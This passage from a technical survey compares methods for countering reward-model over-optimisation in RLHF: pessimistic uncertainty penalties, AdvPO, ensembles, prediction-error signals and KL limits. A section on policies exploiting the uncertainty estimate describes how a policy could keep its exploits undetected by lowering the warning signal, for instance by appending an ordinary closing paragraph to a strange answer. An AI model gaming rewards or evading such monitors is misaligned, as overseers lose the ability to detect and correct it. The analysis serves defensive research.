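The derivation assumes, among other things, that the posterior is Gaussian. The Laplace approximation makes it Gaussian by construction, but an ensemble's scores may not be. If eight members of an ensemble score a response at 3 and two score it at −1, the exact formula with β = 0.25 gives an effective reward of −0.60. The Gaussian formula gives −3.49, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

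The derivation also uses one β for two purposes. In the policy's objective, β limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, and in the adversary's problem it limits how wrong the reward might be. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and note that they can differ. The choice matters a great deal in practice because the KL coefficient then determines c. Zhang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in their runs with human labels, which would make c equal to 10. With no KL penalty, as in most of the RL runs of Gao and colleagues, the formula gives no finite c.

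The adversary also attacks each response separately, so the formula penalises both responses for any uncertainty they share. Computing σ for the difference in reward between each response and a reference response partly fixes this.

Finally, σ has to be scaled correctly. A team that tunes c can compensate for a badly scaled σ without knowing it, and Hahami and colleagues suspect this happens in existing work. But with c fixed at 1/(2β), a σ half its correct size makes the penalty a quarter of what it should be.

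The same paper also derives an uncertainty term with the opposite sign. If a response "succeeds" with probability proportional to e^(r/β), averaging this probability over the posterior gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which includes a bonus for uncertainty. The ordinary training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces the reward with μ and adds neither a bonus nor a penalty. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

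### Choosing among three responses

Suppose best-of-N sampling produces three candidates. The table gives the posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ of each candidate's reward, along with the effective reward μ − σ²/(2β) for three values of β.

| Response | μ | σ | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.35 | 1.60 | −7.40 |
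| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Plain best-of-N selects response 2, which has the highest mean. The penalised version also selects response 2 when β is above 0.76, but selects response 1 when β is between 0.08 and 0.76. Below 0.08, the penalty is so strong that it selects response 3, which has the lowest mean. With the linear penalty, best-of-N selects response 1 for any c between 0.86 and 2.5.

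RL under a KL penalty spreads probability across the responses instead of always picking the one with the highest reward. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 0.5, replacing the plain means with the effective rewards changes their probabilities from 21%, 71% and 8% to 51%, 27% and 22%, so the policy still produces response 2, but much less often.

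### Pessimism about the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues apply pessimism to the policy's average behaviour instead of to each response. Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), looks for the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward head. A head is a vector θ of last-layer weights, and it counts as plausible if it lies in an ellipsoid around the learned weights θ̂:

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂)) ≤ b.

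The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in directions with little. For each policy, the method finds the head in the ellipsoid that minimises

E[θᵀz(x, y)] − E[θᵀz(x, y_ref)],

where y comes from the policy and y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. The policy then maximises this minimum, less the usual KL penalty.

The inner problem has an exact solution. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses, so that the expression to minimise is θᵀg. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θᵀg can't fall below θ̂ᵀg by more than b√(gᵀA⁻¹g), and the head

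θ̂ − b·A⁻¹g/√(gᵀA⁻¹g)

reaches that limit. The policy's objective is therefore θ̂ᵀg − b·u(g) − β·KL, where u(g) = √(gᵀA⁻¹g) is the familiar last-layer uncertainty of the average movement. Apart from the KL term, this has the same form as the pessimistic value in Zhu and colleagues' regret bound.

To train with it, PPO needs a reward for each response, which is the score under the worst head:

r̂(x, y) − b·zᵀA⁻¹g/u(g).

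The penalty on a response depends on how far its embedding points in the direction the policy as a whole has moved. A response whose embedding points the other way gets a bonus.

Zhang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove that this is milder than penalising each response by b·u, since the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. The gap can be large. Suppose each response differs from its reference by a shared step with u = 0.2 and an individual step with u = 1, whose direction varies at random. A per-response penalty averages about 1.02b, but the individual steps cancel in g, which leaves a policy-level penalty of 0.2b. The smaller penalty makes sense if the aim is a high average reward, because errors in unrelated directions tend to cancel.

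The drawback of this mildness is that AdvPO penalises an exploit less when it first appears than when it has spread. Suppose the policy also uses a trick on one prompt in a hundred, in an unrelated direction with u = 5. A per-response penalty subtracts 5b from each response that contains the trick. AdvPO subtracts only about 1.4b, because the trick hardly changes the average. AdvPO's penalty also reaches 5b once half of the responses contain the trick.

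The reference responses keep the method from being too cautious, because the penalty disappears when the policy's average embedding matches theirs. Without them, g would be the policy's average embedding, and even the starting policy would be penalised. The references can be responses from the starting policy or good answers chosen by annotators, and Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response from each training pair. But AdvPO still uses A_sum, which can miss directions that the comparisons never tested.

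### How AdvPO performed

In the gold-model test from the previous section, the gold reward stayed high under AdvPO but fell under ordinary PPO. The AdvPO policy stayed closer to its starting point even though the KL penalty was zero, and u remained stable instead of climbing.

The researchers then trained reward models on human labels and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, because its verdicts often depended on which response came first. If it chose the same response both times, the researchers used that verdict. Otherwise, three people voted. The test covered 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR.

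| Comparison | Anthropic HH: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against a per-response penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

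The per-response penalty uses the same uncertainty estimate as AdvPO, so the second row is the fairest test of the policy-level approach. AdvPO beats the per-response penalty on both datasets, narrowly on HH and clearly on TL;DR.

It is less certain how much of AdvPO's gain over PPO comes from pessimism. On TL;DR, AdvPO without references did no better than plain PPO when each was compared with full AdvPO. Giving PPO the same references shrank full AdvPO's lead from 75–18 to 55–39, and two equally good methods would produce a gap as large as 55–39 in about one trial in eight. The references therefore seem to account for much of the improvement on TL;DR. The researchers also used uncertainty to choose AdvPO's final checkpoint but not PPO's, so some of AdvPO's advantage may come from stopping at a better moment.

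Zhang and colleagues tuned the size of the ellipsoid by trying values of b² between 1 and 15, so b was at most 3.9. The confidence bounds for 4,096 dimensions require b to be at least 65 when the noise and λ are both 1. With an ellipsoid that large, the policy probably could not have safely improved anything.

### Laplace-LoRA and best-of-N

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind of Bayesian penalty on a language reward model, in a small experiment. They used their Laplace-LoRA variance to penalise a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied both the training labels and the gold scores. They drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, enough for best-of-N sampling to reach a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula.

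With the plain proxy, the gold reward eventually fell as N grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy reward gave higher gold rewards at large N. The two penalties performed about equally, though the variance may have done slightly better at lower KL divergence. The effect of the penalty grew with N, as expected if selection increasingly favours responses for which the proxy's predictions are uncertain.

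An ensemble of proxies without any penalty also did much better than the single proxy, and adding a Laplace penalty improved it further. For that combination, Yang and colleagues assume the members' errors are independent, so they divide the variance by the number of members. But models trained on the same comparisons have the same gaps, so the combined penalty is probably too small.

The paper plots these results without stating numbers. It also reports that its method gave the highest gold reward in RL without a KL penalty, but presents no RL results for that method. The experiment therefore supports penalised best-of-N with a very small proxy, but provides little evidence about what happens when training can change a policy's weights to exploit the proxy's errors.

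### Weighting the update instead of the reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm used to train many recent models, samples several responses to each prompt. It gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

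One wrong score can distort the advantages of the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and pulls the group's mean up to 9. As a result, the concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one gets +1.66.

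Their remedy treats the uncertainty of each score as measurement noise.

1. Convert each response's uncertainty into a noise variance nᵢ.
2. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. The remainder, S, estimates how much the responses truly differ.
3. Multiply the advantage of each response by S/(S + nᵢ), and use √S in place of the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 12 for the score of 20 and 1 for the other three scores. S is then 7.2, and the bad answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.19. The good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.33, because the formula still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9, which the unreliable score inflated. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would lower it to about 5.6 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

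This approach multiplies each advantage by a weight between 0 and 1, which never changes its sign. A policy that keeps finding the same overrated response therefore still moves towards it, only more slowly. Pessimism instead subtracts a penalty, which can turn a positive advantage negative.

Pan and colleagues use prediction intervals instead of kernel variance. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating that a response would receive, and conformal prediction then uses held-out data to set the intervals' widths to give a chosen coverage. The intervals partly reflect disagreement among raters, which more data would not remove. Their coverage guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy changes. A team could use last-layer uncertainty in the same formula by setting nᵢ to the posterior variance.

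The conversion from width to noise also looks wrong. A 90% interval for a Gaussian extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.64, which makes the noise variance four times too large. If the average noise variance then exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, S is practically zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

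The experiments test only the reward model. On the half of the test set where its intervals were narrowest, it explained 54% of the variance in ratings on the HelpSteer dataset, against 53% for the best competing methods and 36% for an ordinary model on a random half. Its lead over the best competing methods was similarly small on two other datasets. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they leave policy training to future work.

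### Would a correct belief make penalties unnecessary?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises it. Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian uncertainty solves this problem and whether a penalty is needed.

One argument against penalising uncertainty is that, as noted earlier, a correct posterior stays valid however hard a policy searches. If the policy picks the response with the highest posterior mean, that mean is the response's expected true reward, and a larger search cannot lower it. A penalty could then only reduce the expected reward. In the example of three responses, if the posterior is correct and the errors are independent, response 2 has a 72% chance of beating response 1, and choosing response 1 instead gives up 0.6 of true reward on average.

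On this view, ordinary reward models are over-optimised partly because their scores are not posterior means. Suppose the effect of a response feature on reward has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and the only evidence is one label of 2 with a noise variance of 4. The best fit to the label is 2, but the posterior mean is 0.4. Optimising against the best fit will favour many features whose estimated effects are mostly noise.

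The objection is that nobody's prior is correct and optimisation finds the places where it is wrong. For example, the team might have one such label for each of 10,000 unusual features. Its prior gives each feature's effect a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but most of these features actually make a response worse, and their effects have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.1. The highest label will be about 7.3. The team will then expect that feature to add 1.46 to the reward, but its true effect is −0.31 on average.

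A penalty doesn't automatically fix this. The posterior variance is 0.8 for every feature, so the penalty leaves their order unchanged and can only make a response with none of them the best choice. At β = 0.5 the effective gain is still 0.66, so the policy adopts the harmful feature. It avoids the feature only if β is below about 0.27, a threshold the team couldn't derive from its beliefs.

The team could have removed most of the error by checking its prior against the labels and fitting it to them. The 10,000 labels average −0.5 with a standard error of 0.02, which contradicts a prior mean of zero. This fix requires labels, so it doesn't help with features that no annotator ever saw, and a policy can discover such features during RL.

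Another reply is to include the possibility of exploits in the belief itself. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that response 2 is an exploit with a true reward of −5, its expected reward drops from 2.6 to 1.84, and response 1 has the higher expected reward without any penalty. An 8% chance would be enough. But the comparisons don't provide this probability, so someone has to judge how often unfamiliar, high-scoring responses turn out to be bad, and how bad they are.

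Defenders of pessimism point out that it requires only a set of reward functions that contains the true one, which is weaker than requiring a correct prior. But the set is still defined in the reward model's own embedding, and it must be small enough for the policy to improve at all.

The Bayesian argument is valid, but its premise is least plausible for the responses that strong optimisation produces. A penalty crudely allows for this. Its size has to be justified by evidence from outside the posterior, either gold-model experiments or new labels on responses that the policy has begun to favour.

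### When the policy exploits the uncertainty estimate

Once u is part of the objective, the policy can score higher by lowering u. A response can have a low u because the comparisons cover it well or because the estimate of u is wrong. Optimisation favours responses whose u is wrongly low, just as it favours responses whose reward is wrongly high.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 3 to 10,000 responses that are all bad. For 9,990 of them, the uncertainty u is 2, which correctly triggers a warning. For the other 10 it is only 0.2, because the network maps them close to familiar answers. Without a penalty, a policy that produces these responses at random triggers the warning 99.9% of the time. With the linear penalty and c = 1, the scores become 1 and 2.8, so the policy learns to produce the 10 responses that don't trigger the warning, and its remaining exploits go undetected.

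This can happen through feature collapse or through extrapolation along a well-covered direction. The reward model usually takes its embedding from the end of the text, so a policy might also learn to finish a strange answer with an ordinary closing paragraph. Under AdvPO, which penalises only the average movement, a policy could also offset an exploit on some prompts with an opposite movement on others.

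There is little direct evidence on whether a policy can learn to keep the uncertainty estimate low while exploiting errors in the reward model. Singha found that discounting by ensemble disagreement alone still left about 4 trap visits, compared with roughly zero when annotator disagreement was included, and suggests that the ensemble's members can agree on a wrong value. But the estimate already contained that error, so the result doesn't show that a policy can learn to cause one. In Zhang and colleagues' gold-model test, the uncertainty u stayed flat under AdvPO and the gold reward stayed high, so the low uncertainty was genuine. Without a gold reward, this case could not be told apart from one where the policy had learned to exploit the estimate, because u would stay flat in both.

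A team that penalises u therefore needs a detector that is not part of the objective, such as the Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy or u computed from the embedding of a different reward model. The control group of low-u responses that people label at every check also matters more here. Adding those labels to the training data will further lower u for the exploited responses, but it will also correct their rewards.

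## Choosing between kernel variance, ensembles, prediction error and KL limits

The last-layer uncertainty u depends on a single embedding. Computing it also requires the training comparisons, which teams using somebody else's reward model often lack. They could instead measure disagreement among several reward models, the error of a network trained to predict a fixed target, or the policy's distance from its starting point. Some reward models also output a variance with each score.

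### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) ran an early gold-model test of ensembles against over-optimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They fine-tuned five proxy reward models from one pretrained Pythia model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the reward head's initial weights and the data order. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold scores. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

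They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N with N up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, relative to the average single proxy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

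Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

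Models that shared a pretrained base also shared errors. Responses picked by one model scored much higher under models with the same base than under models with a different base. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tunings of one base and 90% for an ensemble of five models with different bases. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. Judging the RL runs with a separate language model showed more over-optimisation.

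Even ensembles with different bases shared some errors. After RL on a dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length on the summarisation task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data. They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the data, such as Gaussian process preference learning.

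u might not have caught the lists. If list formatting were independent between the two answers in each pair, about 15% of the comparisons would be between a list and a non-list. Those thousands of comparisons would be enough to make u low in any direction of the embedding that mainly represents list formatting.

Ensemble members can also differ in the unknown constant in each prompt's scores. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble works no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. Subtracting each member's score for a reference response would also work. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) report in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that ten identically trained reward models gave very different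 scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may come from the constant, which doesn't affect how the models rank responses.

### When disagreement equals kernel variance

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, analyse ensembles of infinitely wide networks that fit exact numerical labels. Two kernels matter here. One is κ, the covariance between a network's outputs at two inputs over random initial weights. The other is the neural tangent kernel Θ, which governs training. The ensemble's variance at x is

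κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, X)w + wᵀκ(X, X)w, where w = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x).

This is the squared distance that appears in the derivation of the power function, with kernel κ and weights w. The weights κ(X, X)⁻¹κ(X, x) minimise it and would give the squared power function of κ. Training uses the weights for Θ instead, so the ensemble's variance is at least as large as the squared power function of κ.

There is also an upper limit. In this setting Θ is the sum of κ, which comes from the last layer, and a second kernel, which comes from the earlier layers. Replacing κ with Θ in the formula therefore can't lower its value, and w is the best choice of weights for Θ. So

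P_κ(x)² ≤ ensemble variance ≤ P_Θ(x)².

All three are equal if only the last layer is trained, because Θ then reduces to κ. The same holds for linear heads on a frozen embedding, if each head starts from independent standard normal weights and training fits the labels exactly without regularisation. The disagreement between heads estimates P² for the linear kernel, with a large sampling error if the heads are few. Computing u gives this kind of uncertainty directly, so there is little reason to train such an ensemble.

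With ordinary weight decay, the training loss has a single minimum, so every linear head in that ensemble would end up with the same weights and the disagreement would be zero everywhere, including far from the data. Penalising each head's distance from its own random starting weights avoids this.

An ensemble is more useful when its members have different embeddings. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the uncertainty sets of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues account for the limited number of comparisons but not for the chance effects of pretraining on the embedding. Five differently pretrained models can reveal some of the uncertainty from pretraining. The theory doesn't cover this case, because Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when finite-width networks learn new features.

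### Prediction error

Random network distillation (RND) comes from reinforcement learning, where it rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

1. Create a network with random weights and never train it. This network is the target.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs.
3. For a new input, use the squared difference between the two outputs as the warning signal.

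The predictor matches the target on the training inputs, but it isn't trained to match it elsewhere. Neither the prediction error nor P depends on human labels.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance given above. The factor of one half is needed because the predictor and the target both start out random. If each has K outputs, half of the average squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separate networks. In this idealised limit, one predictor and one target with 512 outputs each therefore estimate the variance as accurately as 513 separate networks, with a relative error of 6% by the formula of Hahami and colleagues.

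The paper also constructs a target that makes the link to kernels exact. This target is the gradient of the predictor's initial output multiplied by a random vector, with the last layer's entries set to zero. It supplies the part of Θ that comes from the earlier layers, and the predictor's random initialisation supplies κ. The expected squared error is then P² for Θ, with no factor of one half. In a small experiment with ten training points, the RND errors moved closer to the ensemble variances as the networks widened, for both kinds of target.

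### Predicting reward model features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error as a penalty in best-of-N. They sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and trained a small predictor to reproduce a hidden layer of the reward model on those answers. At test time they put the reward and the squared prediction error on the same scale, then subtracted a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

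The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K in all three cases.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Prediction error alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
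| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline. But choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error and ignoring the reward does almost as well.

On BigBench-Hard, the answer the reward model scored highest at N = 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, far less often than at the best N. The highest scores were misleading, so giving the reward any weight made the selection worse. A moderate penalty can't fix a reward that favours wrong answers. Before using a reward model in a new domain, a team should therefore check on a few hundred labelled examples that the model's choices are correct more often than random ones.

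The result also shows that prediction error measured more than uncertainty about the reward. An ideal uncertainty estimate identifies scores that can't be trusted, but low uncertainty doesn't by itself make a response good. Here, low error meant that an answer resembled the policy's usual answers to school maths questions, which were more often correct. In one pair of examples from the study, the reward model's top choice was long, wrong and in the wrong format, while the penalised score favoured a short, correct answer in the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting formatting mistakes. On an open-ended task, picking the most typical response would probably help less.

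Yu and colleagues train the predictor on the policy's own samples as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, so its error measures distance from the starting policy. It can therefore wrongly flag well-labelled behaviour, as can the Mahalanobis distance used by Miao and colleagues.

The connection to kernels is also looser than in ordinary RND. Suppose an infinitely wide predictor starts at zero and fits one feature f of the reward model exactly. Its error at x is then at most ‖f‖·P(x), by the bound for interpolation. A large error therefore implies a large P, but the error can also be small where P is large, because f may be easy to extrapolate. Random targets avoid this problem by averaging over many functions. Despite this stronger theoretical support, a random target did much worse in the experiments, reaching at most 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward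 model's features.

The predictor also has to be the right size. Larger predictors cut the training error from about 0.25 to 0.13, but final accuracy fell from 81–82% to 78–80%. Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers. A weak predictor can have a large error even on a familiar answer whose features are complicated.

### Limits on KL divergence

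A KL penalty needs no training data or embedding. It restrains the policy's movement in every direction, whether or not annotators have labelled the responses there. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this matches reward model errors poorly when the comparisons come from a different policy, and that teams want the policy to move where the reward is reliable.

KL limits can also fail when a few rewards are extremely wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. They prove that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Under these policies, the average true reward barely changes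 if the true reward is light-tailed.

For example, suppose the starting policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A new policy could produce responses with rewards above 1,000 on one in every 100 prompts, and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would be above 10, and its KL divergence from the starting policy would be 0.15 nats. If those rare responses had rewards above 100,000, one in every 10,000 prompts would be enough to keep the average above 10, and the KL divergence would be only 0.002 nats. If the starting policy's probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, an average of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 6.7 nats.

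The monitoring procedure samples 200 responses at each check, so a check would catch a fault that affects one response in 10,000 only 2% of the time. A team should therefore also log the highest rewards in every training batch. Capping the reward removes this failure. A linear reward head on a normalised embedding already has a cap, because the score can't exceed the length of the head's weight vector times the length of the embedding.

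Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence is unlikely in practice. For example, longer answers may be both better and more overrated by the reward model.

They also examined two reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search found an input that Starling 7B-alpha scored unusually highly, but producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed proxy reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that its errors are light-tailed. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to cap rewards, but they probably don't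 explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

Banerjee and Gopalan combine a KL limit with ensemble disagreement. They multiply each response's contribution to the KL divergence by the variance σ² of its reward, so moving towards uncertain responses uses up more of the limit. They give the best policy as proportional to π₀·exp(r̂/(βσ²)), where β controls the strength of the limit. Adding a constant to every reward would change this policy, although it should make no difference. Solving their problem with a Lagrange multiplier gives π₀·exp((r̂ − m)/(βσ²) − 1), where m is set for each prompt so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy stays the same when a constant is added to every reward.

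### Reward models that predict a variance

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with two outputs, a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. To predict the chance that response 1 beats response 2, the model averages the Bradley-Terry probability over a Gaussian margin with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Training maximises the likelihood of the observed choices.

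Training lowers σ on pairs where the means are in the right order, because a smaller variance makes the observed choice more likely, and raises it on pairs where they are in the wrong order. The variance therefore reflects how often the model is wrong on *training* pairs, which depends heavily on label noise.

A single pair of responses can't determine the variance. If 70% of annotators prefer response 1, a margin of 0.85 with no variance fits that preference rate as well as a margin of about 1.36 with a standard deviation of 2.

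Nothing in the loss makes σ grow far from the data. With a linear output layer, log σ changes at a constant rate along any line in the embedding. If log σ rises in one direction, it falls in the opposite one, and σ shrinks towards zero as the policy moves that way. The uncertainty u grows in both directions.

The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. On five datasets from unfamiliar domains, including legal questions and Japanese text, this measure was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. Penalising this uncertainty during PPO delayed the fall in reward from about step 1,500 to about step 3,000, as measured by a reward model trained on separate comparisons. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models delayed it only slightly.

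However, the overlap measure gives *low* uncertainty to a response with an exceptionally high score, because the response overlaps with few others. This makes it less reliable as a warning of over-optimisation. For example, two distributions with σ = 1 have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when their means are 4 apart. During PPO the measure first rose and then declined, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a shift from exploration to exploitation. A team monitoring the measure could have concluded from the decline that the risk of over-optimisation had passed.

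### Which signal to use

The methods' compute and memory requirements differ by orders of magnitude. Five reward models of 8 billion parameters each take about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and each response needs five forward passes. Predicting reward model features takes about as much compute per response as running the reward model itself. Computing u adds very little. A KL penalty uses probabilities that RL computes anyway, so it makes sense to keep a weak one alongside any other signal, as Coste and colleagues did.

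*RewardUQ* found that starting from a trained reward model made more difference than the choice of uncertainty method, so a team should look for a good embedding before training an ensemble. The recommendations below follow from the evidence above, but no published experiment compares all these signals on the same policy.

| Access to training embeddings | Budget | Kind of shift | Recommended signal |
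| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | One pass over the training data | Responses vary in ways that the comparisons never tested | u, computed from embedding differences |
| Yes | Several full reward models | The embedding may also miss features that matter | u, plus disagreement among models with different pretrained bases |
| No, but the team can read the reward model's hidden states | One small predictor | Unusual formats or styles, compared with the starting policy | Prediction error on reward model features |
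| No, only scores | Several reward models with different bases | Responses that exploit one model's errors | Disagreement about reward differences |
| No, only scores | Almost none | Unknown | A KL limit and a capped reward |
| Either | One new reward model | None; annotators disagree about familiar responses | A learned variance, as a measure of label noise |
| Either | Human labelling | A new domain, or a bias that the annotators share | New labels from careful annotators |
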